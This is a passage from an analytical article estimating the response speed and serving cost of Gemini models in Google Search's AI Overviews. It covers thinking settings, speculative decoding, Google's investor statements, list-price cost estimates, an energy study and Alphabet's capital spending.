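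The newer model may be slower on difficult questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Flash* (2025) found that the new model generated text 22% more slowly than the September 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and used more than twice as many tokens on a demanding set of tests. Together, these figures imply that its answers took more than two and a half times as long to generate. The two results can both be right if the new model does less reasoning on simple prompts and more on hard ones, as Google says it does. They also involve different versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

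None of these speeds were measured in Search. Google uses a customised model in Search, runs it on its own machines, and can give it priority over other work. It may also give the model much more or less text than the 10,000 tokens, or about 15 pages, that Artificial Analysis uses in its standard test of Gemini 3 Flash.

Speeds vary a lot even within the API. The example's figure is 0.89 seconds, but Dataconomy's *Gemini 3 Flash Preview (Non-reasoning)* gives 1.26 seconds from an earlier reading of the same model. In a post on Google's developer forum, *High TTFT (~2s) with Gemini Flash vs ~150ms on Groq*, a developer in India reported getting about 2.1 seconds with short prompts in April 2026. The example is therefore more useful for comparing thinking with writing than for predicting how long anyone waited for an overview.

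### What probably happened in January

The new default's effect on speed depends mostly on whether thinking was on for each model. There is less data on Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off. Design for Online's *Gemini 2.5 Flash* lists an output speed of 108 tokens per second and 0.59 seconds to the first token, which is so short that thinking was almost certainly off. The comparison by Artificial Analysis implies about 280 tokens per second for the September version. The first two rows of this table show a range because they use both speeds.

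| Thinking in Gemini 2.5 Flash | Thinking in Gemini 3 Flash | Change in the wait for a 150-token overview |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Between 0.4 s faster and 0.5 s slower |
| Off | On | 4 to 5 s slower |
| On | On | About 6 s faster |
| On | Off | About 10 s faster |

The first row is the most likely for easy questions. Whitwam reported that Gemini 3 Flash may answer these with little reasoning, and Google is unlikely to have made people wait twelve seconds for a summary in 2025.

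An earlier model change supports the same conclusion. A developer's test in Thought Eddies' *Gemini 2.5 Uses Thinking By Default* recorded 0.42 seconds to the first token for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 9.47 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Flash on its default thinking setting. If Google had used that setting when it brought Gemini 2.5 to AI Overviews in May 2025, the delay would have grown by about nine seconds, and people would surely have complained. Google presumably turned thinking off or kept it very short.

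The effect on hard questions is less certain. According to Whitwam, Gemini 3 Flash may do more reasoning on them. If the older model did little or none, these overviews became slower, though probably by less than the second row suggests, because Google can choose a reasoning setting between "off" and the maximum. An extra 200 thinking tokens would add about a second. Subscribers whose questions went to Gemini 3 Pro would have waited a little longer still for the text to be written.

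### How Google can shorten the wait

Limiting thinking saves the most time, and Gemini 3 gave Google more room to do it. Developers can set how much Gemini 3 Flash thinks, and Google's *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you* claims that even at the lowest level, the model often beats earlier versions set to "high". Dataconomy's figures support this, with Gemini 3 Flash scoring 35 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index without thinking and Gemini 2.5 Flash scoring 27 with it. If Google had been letting the old model think about some questions, it could have switched to the new one with thinking turned off and got better answers much faster.

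Gemini 3 Flash still does worse on tests when it thinks less. In the more recent scores from Artificial Analysis, it gets 26 with thinking and 18 without. Those tests contain a lot of science, coding and office work, so the drop may be smaller for a summary of a few web pages.

Streaming shows the answer while the model is still writing it. People can start reading at the first token, so most of the last part of the formula no longer adds to their wait. In the worked example, the first words from Gemini 3 Flash without thinking would appear after 1.4 seconds instead of 2.1. With thinking on, they would appear after 6.2 seconds instead of 6.9, an improvement few readers would appreciate.

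Google also can't check a whole draft before showing it if it streams the text as it is generated. The hidden overviews that Hu and colleagues found suggest that Google checks some finished drafts, so it may have to wait for the full text of those before showing any of it.

The gradual appearance of an AI Overview's text may be partly an animation. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Testing AI Overview Rendering Animation* (2024) describes two ways overviews appeared on the screen, one slower than the other. Someone timing overviews could therefore record a change in speed when Google had changed only the display.

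Google could also store an overview and reuse it when another person asks the same question. This would avoid nearly all of the delay, whichever model wrote the answer, and would work best for popular questions whose answers rarely change. It wouldn't speed up answers to questions that nobody had asked recently. Google doesn't seem to reuse overviews every time, since Grossman and colleagues got different sources when they repeated a query.

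Google offers developers a different technique called context caching, which stores text the model has already processed, such as a long set of standing instructions, so that the model doesn't have to process it again for each question. This can cut reading time as well as cost, but the model still has to read newly retrieved pages and write a new answer.

### Speculative decoding

Google has confirmed that it uses a technique called speculative decoding in AI Overviews. *Looking back at speculative decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2024) reported that the technique let overviews "produce results faster than before" at the same quality and was still a significant part of Google's work to speed them up.

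A large language model normally runs once for every token it generates. Each run reads all of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from the chip's memory. Modern chips can do hundreds of calculations in the time they take to read one byte, but the model needs only a few per byte, so much of the computing power sits idle.

Speculative decoding uses that power. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in parallel in a single run. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that token with its own. The small model then drafts the next few tokens from there.

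This works because many tokens are easy to guess. Leviathan and colleagues use the example of a text that asks for the square root of 7 and then answers in a full sentence. A small model can copy the "7" from the question into the answer, even if it needs the large model for "2.646".

Suppose the small model drafts four tokens at a time and each has an 80% chance of passing if the ones before it passed. On average, the large model produces 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴, or about 3.4, tokens per run instead of one. The real gain is smaller because drafting takes time too. In the original research, Leviathan and colleagues made translation and summarisation about two to three times faster. In one case, a model with 60 million weights drafted for one with 11 billion.

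The small model doesn't make the answer worse, because the large model accepts its guesses by a rule that preserves the large model's own probabilities. Suppose that, when naming a famous film director, the large model would choose "Steven" 70% of the time and "Quentin" 30%, while the small model proposes "Steven" 80% of the time and "Quentin" 20%. The large model accepts every "Quentin" but changes one in eight "Steven" proposals to "Quentin". The result is "Steven" 70% of the time, the same as without the small model.

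Speculative decoding can speed up thinking tokens as well as visible ones, but it doesn't shorten the search or the reading. The speeds in the worked example may already include this speedup, so dividing those times by two or three would risk counting it twice.

It also can't, by itself, explain a change in January, because Google was already using it in overviews by December 2024. But the gain depends on how well the small model predicts the large one, so it could have changed with the model. Google has also kept improving the method. sysdesign-wiki's *A New Era of Innovation* (2026), a summary of a Google Research post from May, describes exploring several possible continuations at once so that the large model can accept more tokens per step.

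A related technique, the speculative cascade, could reduce the need for the large model. Narasimhan and Menon (2025) point out in *Speculative cascades* that speculative decoding can reject a good draft. Asked who Buzz Aldrin is, the small model might start with "Buzz" and the large one with "Edwin", so the large model rejects the draft at the first word. A speculative cascade can keep the small model's wording if it is good enough. It also avoids the main delay in an ordinary cascade, because the large model checks the draft while the small one is still writing.

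Narasimhan and Menon tested this on other Google models, Gemma and T5, and got better combinations of speed and quality than with speculative decoding. But unlike speculative decoding, a speculative cascade doesn't guarantee the large model's answer. If Google used one in Search, it might be hard to say which model wrote an overview, because the two models could have written different parts of the same sentence.

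### Google's claims about speed

Google promised "the speed you expect of Search" from Gemini 3 Flash in AI Mode, not in AI Overviews. It gave no figure in seconds, and the phrase doesn't imply a specific speed, since people may accept a longer wait in AI Mode than on the results page.

Google's *Gemini 3 Flash* compares the model with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It describes Flash as three times faster, citing Artificial Analysis, and as using 30% fewer tokens on typical traffic. The older overviews probably came from an earlier Flash model, and if so, neither number describes the change readers saw.

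The threefold gain probably reflects more than output speed. Artificial Analysis measured 218 tokens per second for Gemini 3 Flash, and its *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) put Gemini 3 Pro at 128, which it called comparable to Gemini 2.5 Pro. That makes Flash only about 1.7 times as fast as either Pro model. Google may have been counting the time for the whole response, including thinking.

Gemini 3.5 Flash may or may not have written any overviews, but it shows that fast output doesn't guarantee a fast response. Google said it produces tokens four times faster than other frontier models, according to Android Authority's *Gemini 3.5 Flash is here* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) measured over 280 tokens per second, about 70% more than for Gemini 3 Flash at the time, though *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* gives 204. But Dataconomy's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists 18.55 seconds to the first token.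 At that setting, the hypothetical overview would take almost 20 seconds, and the higher output speed would save less than a fifth of a second.

Google's next Flash model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was faster partly because it generated fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the model, tested in July, averaged 1.3 minutes per task, compared with 2.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its output speed was 304 tokens per second, which was not enough of an increase over 3.5 Flash to halve the time without generating fewer tokens.

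Google again promised responses "at the speed of Search" for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Newsroom America reported. According to 24matins' *Google Search passe à la vitesse supérieure grâce à Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026), Google also claims that Hydrogen completes tasks 2.5 times as fast as Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the model is meant to save time by generating less text.

If that gain carried over to overviews, it would save the most time on hard questions. In the worked example, making generation 2.5 times as fast would save 0.4 seconds for Gemini 3 Flash without thinking and 3.3 seconds with thinking on. Google uses Hydrogen for the hardest overview questions, which are the most likely to require thinking.

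## What does it cost to run Gemini 3 across Google Search?

Google doesn't publish the cost of an AI Overview. At the prices it charges developers, writing every overview with Gemini 3 Flash would cost a little over $4 billion a year, about 50% more than with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google's own cost is probably well below that, because it pays no mark-up and can use chips it designed itself. Google has told investors several times that its costs are falling fast, but it has given only percentages.

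These are all serving costs, meaning the cost of running a finished model to answer questions. They exclude what Google spent on training the model.

### What Google has told investors

| Date of statement | Reported fall | What became cheaper | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | More than 90% | Machine cost of a query with an AI Overview | Eighteen months |
| February 2026 | 78% | "Unit costs" of serving Gemini | 2025 |
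| April 2026 | More than 30% | "Core AI responses" in Search | Since the upgrade to Gemini 3 |

Only the first of these is specific to AI Overviews. Alphabet said in its *2024 Q3 Earnings Call* (2024) that it had made the cut since it began testing the feature, while doubling the size of its custom Gemini model. "Machine costs" presumably means hardware and electricity, not engineers' salaries. The comparison also starts from an early experiment, which Google had probably done little to make efficient.

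The original cost per answer is missing, so a 90% cut isn't enough to calculate the current cost. The cut would leave 0.2 cents per answer if the original cost was 2 cents, or 1 cent if it was 10 cents. For a trillion overviews a year, the total would be $2 billion or $10 billion.

The 78% figure covers everything Google does with Gemini, including the chatbot and the models it sells to developers. Alphabet attributed the drop to better models, more efficient operation and fuller use of its machines, but didn't define the "unit" whose cost fell. If the unit is a token, the cost of an answer may have fallen by much less. For example, an answer that uses twice as many tokens, each 78% cheaper, is only 56% cheaper. The average could also fall because Google moved traffic from large models to small ones, even if no model became cheaper to run. Since Gemini 3 came out only at the end of 2025,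 most of the saving must have come from older models.

Google's *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026) repeated the figure in June but dropped the word "unit", so it reads as a 78% cut in "Gemini serving costs". Taken literally, this would mean that Google's total bill fell by more than three quarters while use of Gemini was growing quickly, which is very unlikely.

The most relevant statement is from April, when Pichai said in Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that "since upgrading AI Overviews and AI Mode to Gemini 3", Google had cut the cost of core AI responses by more than 30%. The more natural reading is that responses cost 30% less in April than just after the upgrade, not that Gemini 3 is 30% cheaper than the model it replaced. The upgrade may have made responses more expensive. If an old response cost 100 units and Gemini 3 raised that to 150, a 30% cut would bring it down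 to 105, still slightly more than before. A 30% cut cancels the increase only if that increase was less than about 43%.

Pichai also didn't explain which responses are "core". The Decoder took the figure to cover both AI Overviews and the main responses in AI Mode. If it is an average of the two, overviews may not have become cheaper. For instance, if AI Mode accounted for three quarters of the combined cost, making it 40% cheaper would lower the total by 30% even if the cost of overviews stayed the same.

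The three percentages describe different products and units, so combining them into a total fall of about 98.5% since 2023 would be meaningless.

### An estimate from list prices

Google's prices for developers are public, which makes a rough estimate possible:

annual cost = answers per year × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Input tokens are everything given to the model, and output tokens are what it generates. Every quantity in the formula except the prices is an assumption.

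| Assumption | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searches per year | 5 trillion | The total Chandler used |
| Share with an overview | 25% | Between outside estimates of about 13% and about half |
| Input per overview | 5,000 tokens | Room for instructions, the question and extracts from several pages |
| Output per overview | 300 tokens | A short summary, plus the extra searches the model writes |
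| Thinking | None | The likely setting for easy questions |
| New answer each time | Always | Google hasn't said how many it reuses |

The figure for searches may well be too low by now. Pichai said in October 2026 that queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

With these values, Google produces 1.25 trillion overviews a year. At launch, Gemini 3 Flash cost developers $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, so one overview costs 0.25 cents for input and 0.09 cents for output. The table also uses launch prices for the other models, including the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash at its general release in June 2025.

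| Model | Input price (per million tokens) | Output price (per million tokens) | Cost per overview | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.30 | $2.50 | 0.23 cents | $2.8 billion |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | $3.00 | 0.34 cents | $4.25 billion |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $2.00 | $12.00 | 1.36 cents | $17.0 billion |
| 3 Flash for 90%, 3 Pro for 10% | | | 0.44 cents | $5.5 billion |
| 2.5 Flash for 90%, 3 Pro for 10% | | | 0.34 cents | $4.2 billion |

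The last row resembles Google's routing plan of November 2025. If Google had offered that plan to everyone and sent a tenth of questions to Gemini 3 Pro, it would have cost almost exactly as much as giving everyone Gemini 3 Flash. Sending a larger share to Pro would have cost more. The original plan covered only subscribers, so it would have been much cheaper, but most people would have stayed on the old model.

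These prices are also very close to the invented ones in the earlier routing example, where the three models cost 1, 1.5 and 6 units.

Both of Pro's prices are four times Flash's, so an all-Pro system costs four times as much as an all-Flash one. Each percentage point of questions that Google moves from Flash to Pro adds about $130 million a year. In January, only subscribers could get Pro. If they made a sixth of all searches, which is the upper limit, and Google sent a tenth of their questions to Pro, the annual bill would rise by about $210 million, or 5%.

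#### Changing the assumptions

The cost estimate depends most on how often overviews are assumed to appear and how much text the model is assumed to process for each one. Total cost rises in proportion to how often overviews appear, and outside estimates of that frequency differ by a factor of almost four. Input text accounts for nearly three quarters of the cost with Gemini 3 Flash, and Google hasn't said how much of each page it gives the model. Instructions plus only titles and snippets might come to 2,000 tokens, while long extracts from ten pages could reach 15,000.

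| Share of searches with an overview | 2,000 input tokens | 5,000 input tokens | 15,000 input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | $1.2 billion | $2.2 billion | $5.5 billion |
| 25% | $2.4 billion | $4.25 billion | $10.5 billion |
| 50% | $4.8 billion | $8.5 billion | $21.0 billion |

*Annual cost of writing every overview with Gemini 3 Flash, at list prices.*

The highest figure is 17 times the lowest, so the estimate gives only a rough sense of scale. The ratios between models vary much less. In every cell, Pro costs four times as much as 3 Flash, and 3 Flash costs 41% to 60% more than 2.5 Flash.

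Heavy use of thinking would also raise the cost, because developers pay for thinking tokens at the output price. A thousand of them would add 0.3 cents to an overview from Gemini 3 Flash, nearly doubling its cost. If every overview needed that much thinking, the annual bill would be $8 billion. If only the hardest tenth did, thinking would add less than $400 million a year, compared with almost $1.3 billion for sending the same questions to Pro. That difference may be why Google, by Whitwam's account, let Flash think longer on hard questions for people without a subscription.

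The formula omits several costs, including the searches themselves, the router, and any models that check the answer. It also omits overviews that Google generates and then hides. One hidden overview for every five visible ones would raise the cost by 20%.

### Why list prices are not Google's costs

A list price includes the seller's margin. Google doesn't disclose its margin on Gemini, but Alphabet reported a 32.9% operating margin for its cloud business in the first quarter of 2026. At that margin, the $4.25 billion estimate would fall to about $2.9 billion. This is only an illustration, because Google may price a new model low to win customers or high because demand exceeds supply. The cloud margin is also calculated after expenses such as sales staff, which Search doesn't need in order to use Gemini.

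Google also designs its own AI chips, called TPUs (tensor processing units), so it avoids paying another chip company's profit on each one. Google says TPUs run Gemini in Search. Its chip for running models, TPU 8i, delivers 80% more performance per dollar than the previous generation, so the same work costs about 44% less. But Google had introduced that chip only the week before Pichai reported the 30% saving, so older hardware probably produced most of that saving. Google also uses TPUs to serve developers, so the prices it charges them may already reflect some of this cost advantage.

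#### Batching and utilisation

Google can save a lot of money by batching, which means answering many users at once. Each time a chip reads the model's weights, it can produce the next token for every user in the batch. With 50 users in a batch, reading the weights costs roughly a fiftieth as much per answer, though each answer still needs its own calculations and memory.

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, by Elsworth, Huang and colleagues at Google (2025), explains that larger batches are cheaper but slower. The delay is a problem on the results page, where Google can't make people wait. But 1.25 trillion overviews a year is an average of about 40,000 a second, so even a large batch would fill almost immediately. The paper adds that a smaller model can handle larger batches within the same time limit, so the gap between Google's own costs for Flash and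 Pro might be wider than the fourfold gap in price.

The cost per answer also depends on utilisation, the share of the time that machines are busy. Suppose a machine costs $10 an hour to own and run and can generate 10,000 overviews in that time. Each overview costs 0.1 cents if the machine is always busy and 0.2 cents if it is idle half the time. Google needs some spare machines for surges and breakdowns, but it can reduce the waste by moving models between machines as demand changes, which Elsworth and colleagues say it does in close to real time. Google also has plenty of chatbot, video and cloud work for machines that Search doesn't need at night, although some of that work will peak at the same hours as Search.

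They also describe reading the input and writing the answer on different chips, so that Google can optimise each stage separately. An overview that reads 5,000 tokens and writes 300 could benefit from this more than a chatbot reply to a short question. If so, list prices may overstate Google's cost most for input, the largest part of the estimate.

#### A different model, and answers Google already has

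Search uses custom versions of Gemini, so the public prices may be for models of a different size. Google makes its Flash models partly by distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. It could use the same method to make a model that does little except summarise search results, which could be cheaper to run than any model it sells. But size doesn't reliably predict cost. Google says its custom model for overviews doubled in size by late 2024 while each query became much cheaper.

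Reusing stored overviews would also reduce the bill almost in proportion to the share reused. If a third of overviews came from storage, the bill would fall from $4.25 billion to about $2.8 billion.

Most of these factors push Google's cost below the list price, possibly far below it. But when computing capacity is short, the list-price estimate can also serve as a rough measure of the sales Google gives up by using that capacity for Search. Pichai told investors in April that cloud revenue "would have been higher" if Google had been able to meet demand. The estimate would be a fair measure of lost sales only if developers wanted to buy all of that capacity at full price, and some of it must be idle at quiet times of day.

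### Newer models with higher prices

Google charges developers more for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen than it did for Gemini 3 Flash, so a newer default model could make this estimate out of date. If Google moved every overview to a model that costs twice as much as Gemini 3 Flash, the estimated annual cost would rise from $4.25 billion to $8.5 billion. If that model handled only the hardest tenth of questions, which is closer to Hydrogen's role in overviews, the cost would rise to about $4.7 billion. The increase would be smaller if the model needed fewer tokens for the same answer.

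AI Mode offers some evidence that Google's costs don't follow its prices. In July, Pichai reported that the cost of AI Mode's responses had reached a record low, and he credited engineering and hardware improvements. The low came in the same quarter as AI Mode's switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash, so Google's cost per response appears to have fallen even though the new model has a higher list price. Pichai didn't say when in the quarter the cost was lowest, and it could have been before the switch in May. But Google probably wouldn't have publicized the low if the new model had then pushed the cost back up.

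### What Google's energy study measured

In August 2025, Elsworth and colleagues at Google reported that the median text prompt to the Gemini app in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, about as much as a television uses in nine seconds.

| Part of the system | Energy per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 Wh |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines held in reserve | 0.02 Wh |
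| Cooling and other data centre overhead | 0.02 Wh |

The study's estimate is more complete than most, which count only busy AI chips. Google would have reported 0.10 watt-hours if it had used that narrower method and only its most efficient data centres. The study leaves out training, the user's device and the networks outside Google's data centres.

If an overview used the same amount of energy, 1.25 trillion of them would need 300 gigawatt-hours a year, a steady draw of about 34 megawatts. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $30 million, less than 1% of the $4.25 billion estimate. Even if the energy figure were off by several times, the total would barely change. Chips and buildings presumably make up much more of the cost.

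But there are good reasons not to apply the figure directly to overviews. To produce an overview, the model reads several web pages and writes a short summary, while someone using the app may ask for a long essay. The study measured the machines that run language models, so it doesn't appear to include the energy used to search the web. It also predates Gemini 3, and the figure was falling quickly. Google reported that energy per median prompt had fallen by a factor of 33 in a year, which implies about 8 watt-hours in May 2024. It attributed a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better machine utilisation.

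To get its median, Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind the app, ranked the models by that average, and reported the figure for the model that served the middle prompt, rather than ranking individual prompts. Suppose 40% of prompts go to a model that uses 0.1 watt-hours per prompt, 35% to one that uses 0.24, and 25% to one that uses 1.5. The second model serves the middle prompt, so the reported median is 0.24 watt-hours, but the average over all prompts is about 0.5. In this example, multiplying the median by the number of prompts would miss about half of the energy.

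The same method can make improvements look sudden. In this example, if the smallest model's share grew from 40% to 51%, the reported median would drop from 0.24 to 0.1 even though no model had become more efficient. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very demanding prompts can distort an average. The median is reasonable for describing a typical user, but Google's total bill depends on the average.

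### Capital spending and Search revenue

Alphabet's capital spending, on long-lasting assets such as servers and data centres, rose from $24.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). The 2026 figure was 121% of the cash the business generated, and Alphabet borrowed money and sold shares to cover the difference. To meet its plan for 2026, it would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last three months of the year.

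| Alphabet figure | Annual amount | All overviews on 3 Flash | All overviews on 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and other revenue | $253 billion | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Capital spending | $160 billion | 2.7% | 11% |
| Operating income of Google Services | $157 billion | 2.7% | 11% |
| Payments to traffic and advertising partners | $61 billion | 7% | 28% |

*Overview costs at list prices, as a share of each amount. Capital spending is the total for the four quarters to September 2026. Partner payments are for the first quarter of 2026 and the other two rows for the third, each multiplied by four.*

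Gemini 3 in AI Overviews can't explain the growth in capital spending. Spending was already up 83% in the third quarter of 2025, before Google released the model. Google also needs its machines to train new models and serve cloud customers. Cloud revenue rose 103% in the third quarter of 2026, Xinhua reported, while Search revenue rose 12%. By July, cloud customers had signed contracts for $514 billion of future business. Google doesn't publish what share of its new servers goes to Search or to AI Overviews.

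Capital spending also differs from annual running costs. Alphabet pays for a server up front but records the expense as depreciation over the years it expects to use it. In the third quarter of 2026, its depreciation was $8.4 billion, less than a sixth of what it spent on new equipment and buildings. Much of the cost of this year's construction, including whatever part supports AI Overviews, will therefore appear as an expense in later years.

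Dividing $253 billion in revenue by 5 trillion searches gives about 5 cents per search, roughly 15 times the estimated price of an overview from Gemini 3 Flash. But revenue varies widely between searches. On the April call, an analyst at JP Morgan said that Google had historically shown ads on about 20% of queries. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, did not dispute that share and said there was room for it to grow. If all the revenue came from a fifth of searches, each of those would bring in about 25 cents on average. Many overviews answer questions like how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and some of those pages will carry no ads, so Google has to pay for those answers with revenue from other searches.

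Growth in searches doesn't automatically cover the cost either. Each additional overview costs Google money, but an additional search earns money only if people click on its ads. Search revenue grew by 19%, 17% and 12% in the first three quarters of 2026, even as growth in queries reached a five-year high. This might mean that the new searches are less profitable, but exchange rates also inflated first-quarter revenue growth, and Google hasn't published a figure for query growth.

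Alphabet's accounts are too broad to show what the upgrade cost, and The Decoder noted after the April call that Google still doesn't report its AI figures separately. At list prices, moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash would add $1.4 billion a year, or about $240 million for February and March 2026. Google Services, the division that includes Search and YouTube, earned $40.6 billion in operating income in the first quarter of 2026, 24% more than a year earlier. The extra $240 million would have been about 0.6% of that income.
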